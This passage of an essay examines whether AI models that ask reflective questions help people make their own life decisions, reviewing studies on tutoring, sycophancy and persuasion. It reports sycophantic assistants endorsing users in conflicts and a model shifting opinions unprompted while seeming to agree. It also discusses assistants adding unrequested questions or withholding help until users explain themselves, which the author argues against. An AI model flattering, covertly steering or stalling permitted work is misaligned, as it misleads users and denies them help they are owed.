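Students who received guided hints also sent many more messages but did not report a heavier workload. The explain-back group's ratings of their own understanding were closest to their actual scores. They rated their understanding lower than the ordinary group rated theirs, although they knew more. For someone trying to find out what she wants, knowing accurately what she hasn't yet worked out may be more useful than confidence.

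However, the three special versions also gave shorter answers than the ordinary chatbot and added quizzes and summaries, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Students also skipped much of the optional material. In the contrast version, they answered fewer than a third of the quizzes offered. A cultivating assistant also lets people ignore its questions, and many probably will.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite work by Valdemar Danry and others, in which people became better at spotting bad arguments when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. But they cite a school experiment by Andrea Blasco and Vicky Charisi as evidence that a chatbot's questions can make pupils more engaged without improving what they learn.

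The effect also depends on who is using the assistant. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) discusses research on cognitive forcing, techniques that make people think for themselves before they accept a computer's advice. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, these techniques reduced reliance on bad advice, but mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. In one of de Jong's own experiments, participants made the effort when they felt able to solve the problem and otherwise went along with the AI.

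This is a problem for cultivating, because the people it should help most are those who doubt their own judgement. A woman who has left large decisions to her husband for twenty years may respond to a thoughtful question by asking the assistant what it thinks, as these participants did with a hard problem. An easier question might help her more. For example, the assistant could ask which days at work she enjoys before asking whether she wants to leave her job.

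### Whether the skill remains without the assistant

The best-known test of transfer is an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran at a Turkish high school in 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics, some with a plain chatbot based on the language model GPT-4. Others used a tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to withhold answers and give hints that their teachers had helped to write. The rest had only their books and notes. All of them then sat an exam without any of these aids.

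During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the books group. The tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but even a very large improvement during practice left pupils no better at mathematics on their own than the books group.

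GPT-4 was released in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Greater accuracy could help pupils who read the explanations, but it could also make copying more tempting.

A newer experiment is more encouraging, and its subject is closer to Meyers's. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, taught 270 secondary pupils, aged 14 or 15 on average, to decide how a community should respond to climate change. The problem had no single right answer, and pupils had to weigh cost, fairness and duties to future generations. One group investigated it with an AI assistant that asked Socratic questions, demanded evidence and pointed out whose interests the pupils had overlooked, but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help,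 and a third had ordinary lessons on the same material.

Before and after the lessons, each pupil filled in a worksheet alone. Coders rated each worksheet from 1 to 4 on each of seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the result, for a total between 7 and 28. Pupils had access to the AI only during lessons, so the second worksheet shows what they could do without it.

| Group | Before | After | Average gain |
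|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with the AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

The AI group gained 1.4 points more than the group that investigated without AI (*d* = 0.69). The group without AI gained 2 points more than the pupils in ordinary lessons. So about three-fifths of the AI group's advantage over ordinary lessons came from the investigation, which a teacher could run with printed sheets.

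The AI did more for the skills of acting on a decision than for the skills of reaching one. Its advantage over the printed questions was largest for planning how to monitor the result (*d* = 0.52) and how to carry out the decision (0.44), smaller for thinking of alternatives (0.26), and smallest for comparing them (0.13). The last two steps are the closest to imagination and reasoning on Meyers's list.

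There are several reasons to treat these results with caution:

- Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method. Ninety pupils make up only three or four classes of normal size, so one very good teacher could account for much of the difference.
- Not one of the 1,890 ratings was lower on the second worksheet than on the first. Pupils have bad days and coders are inconsistent, so some ratings should have fallen. Coders who knew which worksheets came second might have produced such a pattern without meaning to.
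- Pupils who checked the AI's claims against their sources more often improved more, but keen pupils probably do more checking and also learn more.
- The second worksheet came soon after the lessons and covered the same subject. Gousopoulos accepts that it remains open whether the gains last and whether they carry over to other issues.

Gousopoulos concludes that AI helps most when its designers build it to ask questions rather than give answers. The experiment can't show this, because no group used an AI that gave answers. Eleftheriou and colleagues did compare the two approaches, but they had no group without AI and did not test anyone later. In the Turkish experiment, which included both comparisons, hints were much better than answers but no better than books.

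### Experiments on personal decisions

Most of this research concerns schoolwork and office tasks, where someone other than the participant can grade the result. The few trials on personal matters mostly study assistants that agree too readily.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. For half of them, the AI tended to endorse what they had done. On a seven-point scale, these people ended up about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The agreeable AI mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the results. The version published in *Science* in 2026 included three experiments with 2,405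 people and found similar results.

Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the experiment shows that an agreeable assistant is worse than a less agreeable one, but not that it is worse than thinking alone. It also doesn't show how the conversations affect people's ability to judge their own conduct in their next quarrel.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which lasted three weeks. In that study, people who talked to an affirming AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their contact with real people. This bears on the communication skills Meyers describes, which a person practises by taking her problems to people who know her and may disagree. But the study did not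 measure how well people could use the advice they got.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants AI advice in 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from what they already favoured, though most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more agreeable weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. Participants also didn't prefer a more agreeable AI, whereas most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did.

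The difference may come from the kind of decision. An AI that advises on an economic choice can tell people things they didn't know. When it advises on a quarrel, it usually hears only one side, and people may value feeling understood more than information. Moving away from an initial preference also doesn't always make a person more autonomous. If Ruth wants to stay at home for good reasons and the AI talks her out of it, she has changed her mind without necessarily reflecting any better.

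There are also a few experiments on moral values. In one, the "ethics dialogue coach" described in the last section shifted people's moral ratings by asking questions, and the change lasted. Like the Tostan evaluation, this experiment recorded people's conclusions rather than their skills, so it shows that a short conversation can change what people value, but not that it can make them better at examining their values.

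No published trial appears to have tested whether using an assistant that asks questions helps people make better personal decisions on their own afterward. Gousopoulos's experiment comes closest because its pupils had to weigh values, but they were deciding for a community, and nobody asked them what they wanted for themselves.

### When prompts replace the habit

Even if reflective questions work while an assistant is asking them, they may not build a skill. De Jong argues that they could cause a new kind of dependence. People who see the same prompt many times learn to dismiss it without thinking, as they do with computer security warnings. Those who keep responding may come to reflect only when prompted, so if they lose the tool, they also lose the practice of checking their own thinking.

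For example, the assistant might ask Ruth to picture an ordinary Wednesday every time she brings it a decision. She answers honestly, and her decisions improve. Then her mother phones and asks to move in with her, and Ruth says yes before she hangs up. Without being prompted, she never pictured a Wednesday with her mother in the house. The transcripts of her conversations with the assistant would not have revealed this problem, because each one would have looked successful.

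De Jong treats the risk of dependence on AI assistants as an open question and cites no experiment that shows it happening. Some of the research he cites is consistent with the worry. In a study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors who couldn't, although the model alone did better. But that model wasn't asking reflective questions. In research on chess players by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback, which suggests that dependence isn't inevitable.

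Meyers's account of upbringing also gives some reason for hope, since she thinks children learn autonomy skills partly because their parents prompt them. A boy whose parents ask why he wants to give up the piano may later ask himself the same question. But parents usually ask less as their children grow up, and other people also expect the children to explain themselves. An assistant that never asked less would be more like a parent who still prompts a grown child. Its user can also keep consulting it for the rest of her life, which a child can't do with a parent, so she may never have to take over the questioning.

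### A trial that could test transfer

De Jong points out that most studies of reflective prompts last a single session, although people cite these studies to support claims about long-term effects. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated support leaves people more, equally or less capable of acting on their own. It recommends comparing people with and without an assistant, or comparing assistants that follow different policies, such as carrying out a request directly or coaching the user to reflect.

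A trial on personal decisions could build on this by assigning individuals at random to four groups for six months:

- People in one group would have no assistant.
- People in another would have an assistant that does what they ask.
- A third group's assistant would ask reflective questions before every important decision.
- A fourth group's assistant would ask the same questions but fade them out as people began to raise the points themselves.

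The researchers would then take the assistants away and give everyone an unfamiliar decision, perhaps about caring for a relative if the earlier decisions had mostly concerned work. Raters who didn't know which group a person came from would score what she did without prompting. They could use the same signs of skill that a developer might use to train a cultivating assistant, such as thinking of more than one option, and would again ignore which option she chose. The researchers would repeat the test some months later.

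If reflective prompts replace the habit of reflecting, people whose assistant always asked questions should do well while they have it. Once it is gone, they should do no better than the group without an assistant, and perhaps worse. If the prompts build the habit, both questioned groups should do better than the group without an assistant. If only the fourth group does better, the benefit depends on fading out the prompts. The researchers could also check for habituation by seeing whether people's answers to the prompts become shorter and more alike over the six months.

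Such a trial would have to be large. If the real effect were as big as Gousopoulos's 0.69, about 35 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. An effect of 0.2, which seems more likely for something as broad as decision-making, would take about 400 people in each of four groups, or 1,600 in all, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

The researchers would also have to recruit people who expect to make several important decisions within the year, such as students about to graduate or workers close to retirement. Invented decisions are easier to score than real ones, but someone who reasons well about an imaginary relative may still give in to her own mother. To measure the volitional skills on Meyers's list, the researchers would need to ask participants afterwards about their real decisions and whether they carried them out.

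## When an assistant should ask questions and when it should simply help

No trial has shown that an assistant's questions make people better at deciding about their own lives. The drawbacks of asking are easier to see. Critics can object that nobody wanted the questions, that questions steer people, that they add work for people who already have too much, and that an assistant will put them mostly to people whose judgement it doubts. Each objection can be answered, but the answers limit when an assistant should ask.

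### Questions nobody asked for

A woman who asks an assistant to write a letter may feel insulted if it questions her about her life instead, just as she would if a post office clerk asked whether she really wanted to send her parcel. The clerk would be overstepping even if the question was a good one.

People can also find questions a nuisance when they want information. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true, with optional hints in eight styles. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the Socratic hint asked how Nike and ASICS are connected, whereas a direct hint would have told people that he co-founded Nike. Participants took 18.3 seconds longer per claim with Socratic hints than with direct ones, and of the two, only direct hints reliably improved their accuracy. Many complained about hints that asked questions,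 but they ranked Socratic hints about as highly as direct ones. A question about Nike is also useless to someone who doesn't know the answer, whereas people often know things about themselves that they haven't yet considered. The experiment is therefore better evidence that questions take time than that they fail in personal decisions.

In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people writing mathematics problems took about twice as long to revise them when an AI asked questions as when it gave direct help.

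Some people want questions. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of students, 54.9% wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to work out what help they need from an AI while they solve a problem. Most participants did not find it distracting, and several said the pause clarified what they were trying to do. But unlike someone who just wants a letter, these people wanted to learn something or solve a hard problem, so they had a reason to put up with a delay.

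One solution is to let people choose in advance. A setting could allow questions about any important decision, only when the user says she is unsure, or never. This suits people who know how they want to use an assistant, but someone like Ruth would probably never turn the questions on. A general setting also doesn't show consent to questions on every subject. A woman who turned on questions to plan her career hasn't agreed to discuss her marriage. The user may not even have chosen the setting herself. Her husband, for example, may have set up the family's account and turned the questions off.

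The assistant can instead ask for consent at the time, as it did with Ruth when it added one question she could ignore below the finished letter. If it had withheld the letter until she answered, she would have had to explain herself to get help, and she might have typed anything to get it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and warns that failing to help usually has a downside. Withholding the letter would go against both principles, while adding a question below it need not.

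A question may sting even if the user can ignore it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, acknowledges that unwanted or frequent questions annoy people, and proposes saving them for high-stakes decisions. It suggests considering whether the user would thank the assistant for challenging her view of the decision, "either now or in hindsight". Including hindsight allows too many questions, because people who interfere in someone else's life commonly expect gratitude later, and the assistant will seldom find out whether it was right. It would be safer to consider whether the user would welcome the question now, or at least not mind it.

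### How a question carries a conclusion

Suppose that Omar, an engineer, tells an assistant that his parents want him to take over their bakery. To help him compare his life with the bakery and without it, the assistant could ask, "What would you be giving up if you took over the bakery?" or "What would happen to the bakery if you didn't take it over?"

The first wording presents his current job as normal and taking over the bakery as a loss, so he will probably think of his salary, his colleagues and his free weekends. The second presents taking over as normal and refusing as harmful, so he will think of his parents' retirement and their staff. Neither wording contains a false statement or a recommendation, but each tends to prompt reasons for one side.

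If the assistant asks both questions, the order may still matter, because Omar may weigh everything else against whatever he thought of first, or get tired and stop after one answer. Both questions also leave out whether he likes baking.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *The AI's Poker Face* that an assistant can shift people's opinions even when nobody has instructed it to persuade them. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without an AI.

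| Position given to the model | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

In the first of these groups, the model had no assigned position, but it still moved people's opinions in one direction. Participants found it about equally persuasive in all three groups, although its actual effect varied, so they judged its influence on them poorly. Without an assigned position, the model also avoided any real challenge to the user in 98% of conversations. This avoidance was not linked to how far opinions moved, but people who experienced it felt more strongly that the model agreed with them. An assistant can therefore seem to agree with a person while changing her opinion.

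Frantzi and colleagues also looked for leading questions, which assume a premise and guide the user to confirm it. When the model defended "too far", it asked them in more conversations than when it defended "not far enough". It also changed the subject more often and engaged less with people who disagreed, perhaps because it had fewer good arguments for that position. The researchers didn't vary the questions separately, so the experiment doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. It also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and some participants may have felt pressure to sound favourable to feminism.

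A shift of 0.37 points is small for one person, and friends probably influence each other more. But friends lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out across a population. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Everyone who uses the same model encounters the same habits. If the model tends to ask what people would give up, many people in Omar's position may stay where they are, and none of them could notice the pattern from their own conversation.

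A company can set such a habit with one decision, for example the policy on break-ups in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI also tells its models to avoid steering users with an agenda, but that rule would not cover a model that happens to ask about losses first, because this habit isn't an agenda. A company or government that did have an agenda could steer users much more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI trying to persuade people had sizable effects on their political behaviour as well as their attitudes.

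Simply helping can influence people too. If the assistant writes Omar's resignation without comment, it advances his parents' plan. A frank recommendation would also push him, but at least he could see it and discount it. Forethought thinks an adviser who knows enough should give a recommendation when the user asks for one. That seems better than OpenAI's 2025 policy of answering with questions for someone who has thought the decision through and wants a second opinion. Omar hasn't asked for an opinion, so a question that covers both sides suits him better.

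Developers could also test whether an assistant's questions steer people's choices. They could take two large groups of people facing similar decisions, such as whether to leave a job, and ask one group about losses first and the other about gains first. If the questions only help people find out what they want, both groups should make the same choices in about the same proportions. If 60% stay in their jobs in one group and 45% in the other, the order of the questions determined the choice of at least 15 people in every hundred. This is a fairer test than checking whether questions change people's minds, because reflection should sometimes do that.

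### When reflection is the wrong work

In Veltman and Piper, Meyers objects to theories that measure a woman's autonomy by her defiance of unjust norms, partly because they leave too much of the fight against injustice to vulnerable people instead of social movements and the powerful. Under such a theory, a woman who faces entrenched institutions would count as less autonomous unless she devised her own way around them and it fit progressive values. Meyers adds, however, that little will improve unless the victims of oppression act together.

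This argument counts against some ways of applying Meyers's theory, though not against the theory itself, which doesn't treat a woman as less autonomous for conforming if she has used her skills well. An assistant that asks questions gives work to the user, who is often the person with the least power in the situation. When a woman's obstacle is money, law or danger, reflecting on what she wants may change nothing, and asking her to do so can imply that the problem lies in her.

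Suppose a care worker's rent has gone up, so she asks an assistant to write a message offering to take two extra night shifts. She already knows she would rather sleep. The assistant should write the message, and could also tell her about any help with rent she may be entitled to.

Suppose a man whose work visa depends on his employer asks an assistant for help apologising to a manager who shouts at him. The assistant would help him more by telling him whether the visa rules let him change employers and where he can get free legal advice. He would gain little from being asked what would make him feel respected.

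Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a text that will calm her partner, who has threatened her. The assistant should write it quickly, give her a helpline number, and warn her that he may be able to read the conversation. It may also need to ask whether she is safe right now, because it needs to know that to help her. Meyers's argument applies instead to reflective questions, which are meant to help the person think.

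Khader points out that outsiders often misjudge what people would lose from a change, which is another reason for caution. The care worker and the man with the visa have probably thought about their situations far more than the assistant has.

Hardship can limit the options a person thinks of. Someone who has been short of money for years may not know that she now qualifies for a grant to retrain. The assistant should tell her about the grant before asking her to reflect, because she can't consider an option she doesn't know about.

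If people with power should carry more of the burden, an assistant could ask them more questions. When a manager asks for a rota that gives every night shift to the newest staff, it could ask how she would explain this to them. Three of Forethought's four test cases involve people whose decisions affect many others: the head of an AI company, an aide to a senator, and an executive who divides computing power between teams. For the company head and the executive, Forethought recommends asking whether such a large decision needs more time or more people. The assistants it tested mostly went straight to detailed advice. Questions like these protect other people more than they develop the user's autonomy, so they need a separate justification, but they shift some of the burden to people with power, who Meyers thinks should carry more of it.

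### Who gets questioned

An assistant can't observe how well someone uses her autonomy skills, so it may guess from her spelling, age, religion or a mention of her husband. If it questions her when she asks for a letter but writes one for a confident banker without comment, it repeats the old insult that people like her need someone to check their decisions.

An assistant will also sometimes guess wrong about when to ask questions. Khader points out that restricting beauty practices might reduce the sexist pressure on disabled women but also take away a way to resist a culture that makes them invisible and treats them as sexless. If an assistant asked a disabled woman who she was wearing make-up for, it could be mistaking her resistance for submission.

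The same problem arises with tools for professionals. A novice may benefit from a system that prompts her to think before it gives advice, but an expert may find this tedious and take it as doubt about her competence. De Jong notes that a system can adapt its prompts to each user only by assessing her competence, which takes away some of her control over her own development. He asks whether the system, the organisation or the professionals should decide who gets prompts, and leaves the question open. An employer or software company has no special standing to say who needs help with personal decisions.

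An assistant should base its questions on the decision and on what the person has written, not on what kind of person they seem to be. Omar's message mentions his parents' wish but not his own. A woman might similarly write that her husband wants to move, or an executive that his board wants him in Singapore, without saying what they want themselves. The assistant should offer a question to all three or to none.

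Developers can check whether an assistant questions some people more than others by sending it pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as the writer's sex. If it questions the woman in 300 of 1,000 pairs and the man in 180, it questions women two-thirds more often. They should also compare the wording of the questions, in case the man gets "What would you enjoy about it?" and the woman gets "Are you sure?"

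An assistant that treats men and women equally in such a test will still ask women more questions in practice if women more often report other people's wishes and leave out their own. This seems acceptable if the questions are useful and easy to ignore, but it is another reason to ask few of them. An assistant can also treat people unfairly by asking too few questions, as when the models in ImpactBench encouraged reflection less often in teenagers than in adults.

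### Five conditions

These replies suggest five things for an assistant to consider before it asks a reflective question:

- **How much is at stake.** Questions take time and can offend, so the decision has to matter. Even Meyers expects people to mobilise their skills for significant decisions, or when they sense trouble, and not for everything they do.
- **Whether the choice is reversible.** Someone who can try a thing and change her mind may learn more from trying it than from answering questions about it.
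- **Whether the person shows doubt.** In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, 73.7% of students wanted a tutor's help when they were stuck midway through a problem, but only 23.0% wanted it when they were distracted. People may be readier to accept help with a difficulty they have noticed themselves.
- **Whether time is short.** If it is, the assistant should help first and leave reflection for later.
- **Whether she has declined.** If she has said that she doesn't want to discuss the decision, or that she has already made it, the assistant should not ask.

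The last two conditions override the others, even though doctors question patients in emergencies and Meyers approves of this. A doctor has to decide whether to act on the patient's answer, whereas an assistant that drafts letters has no such decision to make, so it has less reason to delay people with questions.

An assistant has more reason to ask questions when a person expresses doubt, because saying she is torn invites a conversation. But people who have completely absorbed someone else's wishes may express no doubt, so its absence shouldn't rule out questions. If the decision is important and hard to reverse, and the person has mentioned only what others want, the assistant can still ask one question along with giving the help she requested.

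### Four requests

| Request | Stakes | Reversible? | Doubt? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a film for tonight. My boyfriend likes thrillers." | Low | Yes | No | Enough |
| "The landlord needs our answer by five and it's twenty to. Write and say we'll renew for a year." | Fairly high | Not easily | No | Very short |
| "My parents want me to take over the bakery. Write to my firm and say I'm leaving. I suppose it's time." | High | Not easily | Some | Enough |
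| "After two years of thinking and a lot of counselling, I've decided not to have children. Help me tell my mother." | High | Partly | No | Enough |

The assistant should answer the first request by suggesting a thriller. The user mentions only the boyfriend's taste, but that isn't worth asking about for one evening. It might be if the couple had watched films to his taste on a hundred evenings, but the assistant would have to keep a record of their evenings to notice, and few people would want that.

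For the second request, the assistant should write the email immediately. It can add that the tenant could ask the landlord for two more days, which is useful to know and takes seconds to read. If she gets the extra days and wants to talk about the flat, the assistant can ask questions then.

Omar's request meets the conditions for a question. The assistant should write his letter and add something like, "You've told me what your parents want. What would you enjoy about running the bakery, and what would you miss about your job?" Developers could have the assistant vary the order of the question's two halves so that it doesn't push everyone the same way. If Omar says that he only wants the letter, the assistant should drop the subject. If he wants to talk, the assistant can mention that some firms allow unpaid leave, since three months in the bakery before he resigns might teach him more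 than further questions would.

The woman in the last request has already considered her decision at length, and many people have probably asked her whether she will change her mind. The assistant should help her plan what to say without asking whether she is sure. It can ask how her mother usually takes difficult news, because it needs to know this to help her well. It can't check whether she has thought about the decision for two years. But if she has exaggerated, not asking does little harm, because telling her mother doesn't commit her to anything and her mother will probably ask whether she is sure.
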